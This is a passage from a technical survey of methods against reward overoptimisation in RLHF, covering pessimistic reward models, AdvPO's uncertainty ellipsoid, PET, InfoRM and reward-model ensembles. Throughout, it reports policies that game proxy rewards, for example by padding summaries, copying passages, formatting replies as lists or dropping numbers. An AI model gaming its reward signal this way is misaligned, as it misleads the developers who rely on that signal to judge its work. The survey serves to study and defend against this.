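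A narrower scope requires less computation, and Ono and colleagues also cite evidence that uncertainty sets covering all the parameters are too pessimistic. But *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), the preprint of Zhang, Ton and colleagues' paper, suggests that adding intermediate layers might make uncertainty estimates more accurate.

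### Turning the adversary into a supervised loss

One way around the inner minimisation is to solve it on paper. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a penalty version of the data-fit set:

maximise over π, minimise over r: η (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r).

L(r) is the average preference loss, and the base distribution has the same role as Zhan and colleagues' reference. The weight η replaces the slack. A small η keeps the adversary close to the best fit, while a large one lets it accept a worse fit to get a lower reward.

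They first exchange the order of the two optimisations, so that the policy responds to a given reward model. That inner problem has the exact solution given earlier, in which the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Turning the solution around expresses the reward through its own best policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When they substitute this into the objective, the prompt term cancels and the reward model disappears:

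minimise over π: ηβ E_base[−log π(y | x)] + L(β log(π/π_ref)).

The first term is an ordinary supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate responses from the base distribution. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as that distribution. The second term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call the combined method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

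They illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a has any positive probability, so a policy that splits its probability equally between a and the worthless c minimizes the loss. The supervised term is lowest when a has a probability of 1, which removes c. Because no comparison includes c, a reward model can give it an arbitrarily low score and still fit the data, so the robust policy avoids c and would do so even if c were the best of the three.

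In this method the language model also serves as the reward model, so the uncertainty covers all of its trainable weights. However, the two optimisations can be exchanged only under a condition on the class of reward models. The condition is met if the class is compact and convex, where convex means that the average of any two members is also a member. Linear heads on fixed features with bounded weights satisfy this. Networks of a fixed size generally don't, because a network that averages the scores of two others may need to be larger than either. For a real language model, then, the supervised loss approximates the worst case over all its weights.

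### Adversarial fine-tuning of the reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep a separate reward model and make it pessimistic before the final policy training begins. Their method, PET, solves

minimise over r: [ maximum over π of (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) ] + γ L(r),

where γ (which they write as β) is the weight on fitting the preference data. The inner maximum covers only best-of-n policies, which all sample from the same base model but may select with different reward models. For a given r, the best of these policies simply selects with r itself, so the inner problem needs no training.

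PET starts from an ordinary fitted reward model and updates it repeatedly. For each prompt in a batch, it draws n responses from the base model, selects the one with the highest current score, and draws one more response from the reference policy. It then takes a gradient step on the reward model to lower the selected response's score relative to the reference response's, while keeping the preference loss low. The step treats the selected response as fixed. This is valid because the selection was already optimal for the current scores.

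Xu and colleagues don't state which parameters this step updates. They mention neither frozen layers nor adapters, so presumably all of the reward model's roughly one billion parameters train. The data-fit term and the training schedule both limit how far these parameters move. PET runs for one epoch with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rate for policy training. With PET's optimiser, a thousand steps at that rate would move each weight by roughly 0.00003 at most. In practice, the adversary therefore searches a small region around the fitted model, even though the objective sets no radius.

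After this fine-tuning, the reward model's preference loss was as low as before. That supports the case for looking beyond the fitted model, because two reward models that agreed with the data equally well led to very different policies. Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and a larger language model judged the results against human summaries:

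| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Original | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| After PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PET prevented the collapse. Its gain over the usual recipe, which uses the original reward model with a KL penalty, was only 0.6 points. In direct comparisons, the PET policy won 57.2% of the time against that recipe but only 50.1% against DPO. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3 and DPO 95.0. Repeating the PET run with another random seed lowered its average to 96.1, which implies that the second run scored about 93.9, below DPO.

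The gains were clearer with best-of-n sampling than with PPO. PET raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 samples, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. The original model's win rate never fell as n increased, so this comparison shows no visible reward hacking for PET to prevent.

Xu and colleagues also tested RPO, which scored lower than DPO on both summaries (34.0% against 38.8%) and reviews (93.5 against 95.0). Liu and colleagues had found that RPO consistently outperformed DPO with larger chat models, so the benefit of the supervised term appears to depend on the setting.

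PET's theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to its best policy. The theorem covers best-of-n policies, and the best-of-64 sampling used in PET has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from its base model, while the PPO policy reached 114. The proof also assumes that the final reward model is the worst one for the policy it produces, which the objective alone doesn't ensure. Suppose there are no data and only two candidate reward models. The first scores response A at 1 and B at 0, and the second does the reverse. Both solve PET's problem equally well, but the first leads to a policy that nearly always picks A, and the second would score that policy far lower. Liu and colleagues obtain the property that PET's proof assumes from their convexity condition and the KL penalty, whereas Xu and colleagues drop the penalty and state no condition in its place.

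Xu and colleagues show that a pessimistic reward model can withstand strong optimisation, but they didn't repeat PET with a frozen backbone. Applying the same data-fit term and cycle to the head alone might have worked as well.

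## Uncertainty over the last layer only

Fixing the backbone leaves errors in the features out of the worst case, but it allows the inner minimisation to be solved with an exact formula, whereas minimising over a whole network takes far more computation.

### Pessimism with known features

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) make the idealised assumption that the true reward is exactly w*·h, where the feature vector h is known for every response and only the head w* is unknown. They acknowledge that OpenAI also trained the features of InstructGPT's reward model, but treat the features as fixed to simplify the analysis.

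Their uncertainty set is an ellipsoid built from the training pairs. Let u_i be the difference between the two feature vectors in pair i, and let Σ be the average of u_i u_iᵀ over n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted head ŵ satisfies

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

where the length of a vector x is √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)x), d is the number of head weights, B is a bound on the head's length and C is an unspecified constant. The factor γ shrinks quickly as the range of possible scores grows. The pessimistic policy maximises the lowest expected reward over all heads within this distance.

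Maximizing worst-case reward over the ellipsoid limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one, provided the ellipsoid contains the true weights w*. Let J(π) be a policy's true expected reward and Ĵ(π) its worst-case reward over the ellipsoid. Since the ellipsoid contains w*, Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximizes Ĵ, so the best policy π* satisfies Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂). The shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) is therefore at most J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), which depends only on how well the data determine the reward of π*.

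Maximising the fitted reward gives no such protection. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which this policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 however many comparisons the developers collect, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. Such a failure can happen when a response appears in only one comparison. If its true score is 1 below its rival's, it still wins 27% of the time. After such a win, maximum likelihood puts its score as far above the rival's as the bound on the head permits, and further comparisons between other responses never correct the mistake. The ellipsoid is long in the direction that separates these two responses, so the winner's worst-case score is low.

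As in Zhan and colleagues' method, the worst case needs a baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' example, one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). The features in every training pair therefore differ by (0, 1) or its negative, so the first weight cannot be estimated from the data. With λ = 0.0001 and a radius of 1, the uncertainty of the first response's score is about 100. Subtracting the other response's features leaves (0, 1), which reduces the uncertainty to at most 1.

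For any given head, subtracting a fixed reference vector v from all features lowers every policy's reward by the same amount, so the policy with the highest reward stays the same. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

### AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of ellipsoid to reward models with seven billion parameters, in a method called AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation). They begin by summarising the features of all chosen and rejected responses in the preference data:

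M_D = λI + Σ_i (h_w,i h_w,iᵀ + h_l,i h_l,iᵀ).

Here h_w,i and h_l,i are the feature vectors of the preferred and rejected responses in pair i. The uncertainty of a new response with features h is

U = b √(hᵀ M_D⁻¹ h),

which is small if many training responses have features pointing in a similar direction. The calculation is cheap because the matrix needs inverting only once. With 4,096 features, the inverse has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. A second reward model with seven billion parameters would take 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

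The objective they wanted to solve was a worst case over all the reward model's parameters, within a region that contains the true ones with probability 1 − δ. They found that minimisation intractable, so they kept the backbone at its fitted values and let only the head vary, within ‖w − ŵ‖ ≤ b as measured by M_D. They also subtracted the expected reward of a set of reference responses. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the references, the worst head is

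w_worst = ŵ − b M_D⁻¹g / √(gᵀM_D⁻¹g),

and the policy's worst-case gain over the references is

g·ŵ − b √(gᵀM_D⁻¹g).

This is the earlier ellipsoid formula with the difference g as its gradient. Each response's reward is its score under the worst-case head, w_worst, which changes during training because g depends on the policy.

Suppose, for example, that h has two entries, one for how directly a response answers the question and one for how many sources it cites. The fitted head is (1, 1). The training data cover directness well and citations poorly, so let M_D be diagonal with entries 100 and 4. The radius b is 3, and the references have average features (2, 3).

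| Policy | Average features | Fitted gain over references | Worst-case reward, no reference term | Worst-case gain, with reference term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the references | (2, 3) | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Answers more directly | (4, 3) | 2 | 2.34 | 1.4 |
| Cites more sources | (2, 5) | 2 | −0.52 | −1 |
| Cites no sources | (2, 0) | −3 | 1.4 | −7.5 |

The fitted model assigns a gain of 2 to both the policy that answers more directly and the policy that cites more sources. With the reference term, the worst head for the more direct policy is (0.7, 1), which leaves most of the gain. The worst head for the policy that cites more sources is (1, −0.5), which turns the gain into a loss.

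Without the reference term, the policy that cites no sources scores higher than one that matches the references (1.4 versus 0.46), even though its fitted reward is 3 points lower. It scores higher because it avoids the poorly covered feature. The reference term removes the incentive to avoid that feature by making the penalty depend on how far the policy moves from the references in either direction. For the policy that cites nothing, the worst head becomes (1, 2.5), which lowers the policy's score more for the missing citations.

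Zhang and colleagues show the same effect algebraically by expanding the penalty, which gives an extra term that pulls the policy's average features towards those of the references. They argue that this helps as long as the references have a positive true reward on average. That condition is hard to check because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. But the policy can always get a worst-case gain of 0 by matching the references, so the references need to be good answers. Their gold-model experiments used the preferred responses in the dataset as references. If those responses share a flaw, the policy can copy it without penalty.

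The theoretical radius is far too large to use here. Zhu and colleagues' formula gives about 6,800 for a head with 2,048 weights at 95% confidence, with C = 1, no λ term, a product of 5 for the bounds on the head and features, and distance measured with the sum over pairs instead of the average. Zhang and colleagues instead tune b, trying values from 1 to about 3.9. The ellipsoid they use in training therefore has the shape recommended in theory but no proven probability of containing the true head.

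### The dropped backbone term

Zhang and colleagues justify leaving out the backbone with a theorem. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between the true and fitted rewards of a response is at most

b √(hᵀM_D⁻¹h) + constant.

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel, a matrix comparing the gradients of different examples' scores, is positive definite. At this width, training changes each weight so little that the score is almost linear in all the weights together. The true reward then splits into a head part, w*·h, and a backbone part. The backbone part multiplies the initial head weights by the derivatives of the features and by the distance from the initial backbone parameters to the true ones. It has the same form as the backbone term in the full sign-preservation radius.

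The proof bounds the backbone part by a constant, which Zhang and colleagues drop because it doesn't affect comparisons of uncertainty between responses. But responses with the same bound can have different errors. If the constant is 2, the backbone might overrate one response by 2 and underrate another by 2, which would distort the gap between them by 4 without changing either value of U. More preference data reduce the head term, but nothing in the theorem reduces the constant, so the constant that the method ignores may eventually be larger than the head term.

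They also give an empirical reason for focusing on the head. Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a language model features that work for many tasks, whereas the head is trained only on the preference data. In experiments they cite, retraining only a network's last layer on a small dataset free of a misleading correlation made the network much more robust. In other work they cite, language models fine-tuned on a weaker model's noisy labels still performed very well once researchers refitted the head to correct labels.

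Both findings support the claim that a good head often exists for a given set of features. They don't show that this head is close to the fitted one, and in both cases the researchers needed better labels or cleaner data to find it. If a developer has no such data and sets a small b, the ellipsoid may exclude the good head. The contrast between general features and a specific head is also weaker for reward models than for pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward model's backbone as trainable, so the preference data shape the features too.

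If the backbone gives the same features to a response with a genuine source and one with an invented source, every head gives both the same score, and both have the same U. More data can increase the false confidence. If developers collect four times as many responses with genuine sources and similar features, M_D grows about fourfold in the direction of those features and U halves for both responses.

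### Feature differences and the Laplace ellipsoid

Even if the features are perfect, M_D can overstate coverage because it adds up the features of individual responses, while the matrix in Zhu and colleagues' analysis uses differences within pairs. A feature that varies between prompts but never within a pair counts as well covered in M_D, even though the comparisons provide no information about its weight.

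This example has two features and 1,000 training pairs, 500 about law and 500 about cooking. Directness is 0.5 for one response in each pair and −0.5 for the other. The citation feature is 1 for both responses in every law pair and −1 for both in every cooking pair. The table shows the uncertainty for a unit change in each feature, with b = 1 and λ = 1. The Laplace columns use the matrix of weighted feature differences introduced earlier, with every p_i equal to 0.5.

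| Feature | Entry in M_D | Uncertainty from M_D | Entry in Laplace matrix | Uncertainty from Laplace matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | 501 | 0.045 | 251 | 0.063 |
| Citations | 2,001 | 0.022 | 1 | 1 |

The data contain no information about the weight on citations, because annotators never chose between a response with citations and one without. Yet according to M_D, the data determine this weight better than the weight on directness. If the fitted head puts a positive weight on citations, perhaps by chance, a policy can learn to add legal citations to recipes at almost no penalty. The reference term doesn't prevent this, because the policy's recipes differ from the reference recipes in their citations, and M_D penalizes that difference only slightly.

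The same problem affects the proof of the theorem. Zhang and colleagues bound the distance between ŵ and w* using a step borrowed from models in which each observation depends on a single feature vector, but under the Bradley-Terry model each observation depends on the difference between two feature vectors. The borrowed step would imply that two heads must be the same if they make identical predictions on every training pair. Two heads that differ only in their weight on citations are a counterexample. M_D would suit data in which annotators rated each response on an absolute scale.

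Ono and colleagues' Laplace approximation avoids the error because its matrix comes from the curvature of the preference loss, which depends only on differences in reward.

Developers can add this approximation to a reward model after training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen backbone, without changing the training procedure, and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label next. Zhu and colleagues had suggested a similar strategy, looking for pairs of responses whose feature difference the existing data cover poorly.

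Pessimism only avoids uncertainty, but collecting labels can resolve it. In the example above, two recipes that differ only in their citations have a feature difference of 2. With p = 0.5, having annotators compare them once raises the Laplace entry for citations from 1 to 2 and lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.71. Ten comparisons lower it to 0.30. Choosing pairs to label this way still depends on the backbone, because if it gives two responses identical features, their difference is zero and the pair would never appear worth labelling.

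### Testing the uncertainty signal

Despite these theoretical problems, AdvPO's uncertainty might track reward errors in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested this using gold reward models with 13 billion parameters and proxies with 7 billion. They used two datasets, the TL;DR summaries and Anthropic HH, which has about 170,000 dialogues with comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They labelled the proxy's training pairs with the gold model and flipped a random 30% of the labels. They then trained policies with PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to provoke as much reward hacking as possible.

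Every ten steps, they recorded the proxy score, the gold score and the uncertainty of the policy's responses. For comparison, they measured how much the scores of three separately trained reward models varied. The table gives the correlation between each uncertainty estimate and the gap between proxy and gold scores.

| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO, one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
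| Three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

AdvPO's estimate did at least as well as three models of the same size and used about a third of the memory. The smaller models did much worse, and adding two more of them didn't produce a reliable signal on TL;DR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward model size may matter more than the number of models. When they repeated the test with a single 3B reward model and a 3B policy, AdvPO's uncertainty still rose with the gap.

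These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare quantities logged along a training run. During reward hacking, the gap grows over time, and so does almost anything that measures the policy's distance from its starting point. If one quantity grows in proportion to the number of steps and another in proportion to the square root of that number, their correlation is 0.98 even if they have nothing else in common. The test therefore shows that average uncertainty rises as a run goes wrong, which could help a developer decide when to stop. For the penalty to improve the training signal at a given step, the responses with more uncertain rewards must also be the more overrated ones, and correlations along a run don't test this.

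A comparison with another method provides some evidence that the signal contains more than a trend. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible Bayesian regression model, to the same last-layer features, using 2,000 randomly chosen training examples. On TL;DR, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed. AdvPO's uncertainty did not, so it followed the gap between the two scores more closely in this run, even though both estimates used the same features.

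### An information bottleneck

The usefulness of a head-only ellipsoid depends on whether bad responses have unusual features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model, InfoRM, to make such features more likely. InfoRM compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, which a small neural network turns into a score. Its training objective, an information bottleneck, rewards vectors that predict the preference labels and penalises any other information they retain about the text.

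Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers among these vectors. GPT-4 looked for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward,

γ √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ_sft⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ and Σ_sft are the mean and covariance of the vectors for responses from the initial fine-tuned model, and γ here sets the strength of the penalty. In a test with Llama2-7B, this distance separated hacked responses from normal ones, while Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not. That result favours an ellipsoid over a ball, at least for these features.

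The penalty has the same form as AdvPO's uncertainty, and Miao and colleagues present it as equivalent to pessimism over a linear head. They start from an ellipsoid based on feature differences, and assume that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the initial model's distribution and that the features average zero. The matrix for differences is then about twice the matrix for single responses, so they replace the first with the second. Solving for the worst head gives the penalty without μ, and they add μ afterwards as a reference vector.

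InfoRM's final network isn't linear, so the derivation's worst case over linear heads is only an analogy for it. The derivation also finds a separate worst head for each response and treats the result as equal to the worst case under one head shared by all responses, although separate worst cases are generally harsher. Its independence assumption brings back the problem with M_D, because two responses to the same prompt tend to have similar features. If a feature has a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, its within-pair differences have a tenth of the variance that the derivation assumes, so the derivation understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.2.

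The penalty may still work, for the empirical reason that motivated it. Miao and colleagues added it to InfoRM with Llama2-7B. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the policy trained with the penalty 39.2% of the time and those of the policy trained without it 16.3% of the time; the rest were ties. On helpfulness prompts, the margin was only 28.2% to 24.2%. The penalty may have helped less there because InfoRM alone had already eliminated visible reward hacking on the helpfulness prompts, while some remained on the harmlessness prompts.

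Their comparison with an ordinary reward model is less encouraging for AdvPO, which relies on an ordinary model's features. In those features, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The two findings are compatible, because average uncertainty can rise during a run even if many individual outliers are harmless. However, the evidence about ordinary features comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, and from GPT-4's judgements of which responses were hacked.

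### The length of the feature vector

A head-only set also treats the length of each feature vector h as fixed. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* identifies excessive variation in this length as the main cause of overoptimisation in reward models. Because the score is w·h, lengthening h without changing its direction makes the score more extreme.

Pessimism over the head offers only partial protection against this. If we multiply h by a factor c, both the fitted score and the uncertainty grow by the same factor, and the worst-case score becomes

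c (ŵ·h − b √(hᵀM_D⁻¹h)).

If the bracket is positive, longer vectors still receive higher worst-case scores. In the earlier two-feature example, each unit of directness adds 1 to the fitted score and 0.3 to the penalty. A response with features (10, 0) therefore has a worst-case score of 7, while one with (1, 0) has a score of 0.7. If the backbone has exaggerated the difference between two similar answers, the ellipsoid removes less than a third of the exaggeration.

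*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* proposes correcting the problem during reward-model training by penalising the model whenever the scores in a batch don't sum to zero. Large positive and negative scores may cancel in one batch but are unlikely to do so in every random batch, so the penalty discourages extreme scores. With high-quality training data, the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward models outperformed the previous best of that size by more than 5% on complex preference-prediction tasks. Policies trained against these models produced responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers.

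## Uncertainty over adapters, several heads or several models

Ensembles are a compromise between a head-only uncertainty set and one over all the parameters. Developers train several reward models and treat them as the entire uncertainty set, so they can find the worst case by comparing a few scores. The uncertainty covers whatever differs between the models, which can be the head, a small adapter, all the weights after fine-tuning with different random seeds, or the pretrained networks from which fine-tuning starts. The radius of the set depends on how far apart the training runs finish, so developers don't choose it directly.

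### Scoring rules

Suppose m reward models score a response, and their scores have mean r̄ and standard deviation s. The simplest rule uses r̄. Worst-member scoring uses the lowest of the m scores. Mean-minus-spread scoring uses r̄ − c·s or r̄ − c·s², where c sets the amount of caution. The table applies r̄, the lowest score and r̄ − c·s to three responses, with five reward models and c = 1.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus s |
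|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A ranks first by the mean, but B, on which the members agree, ranks first under both cautious rules. Those two rules rank A and C differently. One member gives C a much higher score than the other members do, as happens when a policy exploits a flaw in a single reward model. That high score has no effect on worst-member scoring, but it lowers C's total under the spread rule.

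Worst-member scoring has no coefficient to tune, but it becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows. If the scores are independent draws from a Gaussian, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five is 1.16 below, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Even if the true reward were one more independent draw from the same Gaussian, it would fall below every member of a five-member ensemble one time in six.

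Mean-minus-spread scoring is a worst case over more reward models than the ensemble contains. Consider every reward model of the form

r̄ + (1/√m) Σ a_i (r_i − r̄), with ‖a‖ ≤ c.

By the ball formula, the lowest score any of them gives a response is exactly r̄ − c·s. The members' deviations from the mean sum to zero, so five members span at most four independent directions. An error outside those directions adds nothing to the penalty, however large c is. The version with s² penalizes the adversary for distance instead of setting a fixed limit. It also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so c has to be halved to keep the same balance.

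Each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which can determine which ensemble member gives the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) limits these constants by adding 0.01 × (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Averaging the members' scores doesn't need this correction, because the average of the constants is the same for every response to a prompt.

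### Different fine-tuning seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of ensembles against reward hacking in language models. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of the same pretrained network on the same preference data, varying only the initial values of the head and the order of the training examples. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

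For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Using the lowest score from any member, or the mean minus half the variance, did not lead to reward hacking, but using the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

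Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With either rule, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the training reward included a variance penalty. Four members were enough to get most of the benefit.

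These experiments compare several models with one, but the variation between the models always comes from the fine-tuning seed. They therefore show that this variation is useful, but not how much error it fails to reveal.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models in each set had similar accuracy on held-out preference data. For TL;DR summaries, the models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

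The differences emerged once a reward model selected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues let one model choose the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choices. The table shows how much lower the others' scores were, on average, than the selecting model's.

| Reward model size | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.08 | 0.28 |
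| 770 million | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Models from the same pretraining run detected less than half of the exaggeration that models from other runs detected, and under a third at the two smaller sizes. This is the most direct evidence that widening the scope reveals more error, because the data, architecture and fine-tuning procedure were the same throughout.

Better detection also led to better selection. A larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same preferences, compared the chosen responses with those of the initial policy. These are the win rates for reward models with 3 billion parameters, with 64 candidates for each summary and 32 for each reply in a dialogue about helpfulness:

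| Reward | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, lowest | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean gave the best results here. It isn't a pessimistic rule, so the gain came from averaging out the members' separate errors. Taking the lowest score kept only part of that gain. But with the smallest reward models, whose scores were noisier, the lowest score did slightly better than the mean on summaries (72.7% against 72.1%).

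In reinforcement learning, varying the pretraining seed mattered most at the middle reward-model size. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient on the summarisation task from 0.03 to 0.01, which let the policy move further from its starting point. With reward models of 770 million parameters, the larger model's score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for one that varied the pretraining seed (all ensembles used the mean). The score fell in all three cases at 220 million parameters and rose in all three at 3 billion, where the two ensembles finished almost level, at 2.36 and 2.37.

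The evaluating model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the results for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those data. Ensembles again did better than single models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first had. In best-of-n selection, it confirmed the advantage of pretraining seeds for summaries. For dialogue, it showed no significant difference between the kinds of ensemble.

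### Errors that every member shares

Even with different pretraining, the ensemble members rewarded some of the same features, which the policy learned to exploit. In the dialogue task, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50% under the ensemble, although only about 8% of the preferred and rejected replies in the training data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

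Eisenstein and colleagues traced these changes using the mean, but a cautious scoring rule would have the same problem, because if every member gives a list a high score, the lowest score is high and the spread is small. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pairs determine how the members behave near the boundary between good and bad responses, while the policy moves into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

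A simple model shows why the spread is a poor guide when errors are shared. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The error of an average over m members then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m,

while the expected variance between the members' scores is (1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m. For five members:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the mean | Typical spread between members |
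|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Raising the correlation increases the error and halves the spread used to detect it. At a correlation of 0.8, adding members hardly helps, and even 100 members leave a typical error of 0.90. More varied members therefore make the average more accurate and their disagreement more informative.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a corresponding result for the policy. They treat the ensemble members as independent draws from a distribution of reward models, such as repeated training runs, and assume that training finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. As the number of members m grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the distribution's average reward model, with an error that shrinks as 1/√m.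 The latter policy is the best one if the average reward model is correct, but adding members does not remove any bias in that average.

The theorem justifies averaging the ensemble's scores but doesn't cover taking the lowest one. Its rate is more informative than its constant, which can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β when scores lie between −R and R and the KL coefficient is β. With R = 5 and β = 1, this is about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments because they regarded the effect as well established. The experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024.

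### Several heads on one backbone

Pretraining a large network five times is rarely practical, and five fine-tuned copies need five times the memory of one. The cheapest alternative shares the backbone and duplicates only the head. For a reward model with seven billion parameters and 4,096 features, stored at two bytes per number, the approximate costs of five members are:

| What differs between members | Memory for weights | Passes through a full network per response |
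|---|---|---|
| Heads | 14 GB | 1 |
| Adapters of 6 million parameters | 14.1 GB | 5 |
| Fine-tuned networks | 70 GB | 5 |
| Separately pretrained networks | 70 GB, plus five pretraining runs | 5 |

Using several heads instead of several models saves resources but may remove the variation that makes an ensemble useful. On a frozen backbone with a penalty on large weights, the preference loss has a single minimum. Five heads trained to that minimum on the same data would be identical whatever their seeds, so they would show no disagreement even if the data were scarce. Without the penalty, plain gradient descent never changes the part of a head that is orthogonal to every feature difference in the training pairs. In those directions the heads differ only by their random initial values, so the size of their disagreement depends on how the developer initialised them.

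Experiments give mixed results on whether an ensemble of heads can match an ensemble of full models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarises a comparison by Shun Zhang and colleagues (a separate group from the one behind AdvPO). In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of last layers brought only limited improvements, while ensembles of low-rank adapters did about as well as ensembles of full models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports results similar to those of a full ensemble using several linear heads on one backbone. It fine-tunes the backbone through the heads and takes the lowest score. Fine-tuning the backbone makes the problem non-convex, so the heads need not converge to the same solution, but none of them can reveal a distinction that the shared backbone has lost.

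Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, made the heads differ by training them on different examples. Their reward model, built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, has five heads, and each training example goes to one head chosen at random. Each head outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, from which the model draws a score. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the five heads form the uncertainty set. The training objective combines the nominal reward with the worst case over that set.

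The standard deviations are harder to interpret than they look. Yan and colleagues train the heads with a squared-error loss. If that loss compares a sampled score with a fixed target t, its expected value for a head with mean μ and standard deviation v is

(μ − t)² + v².

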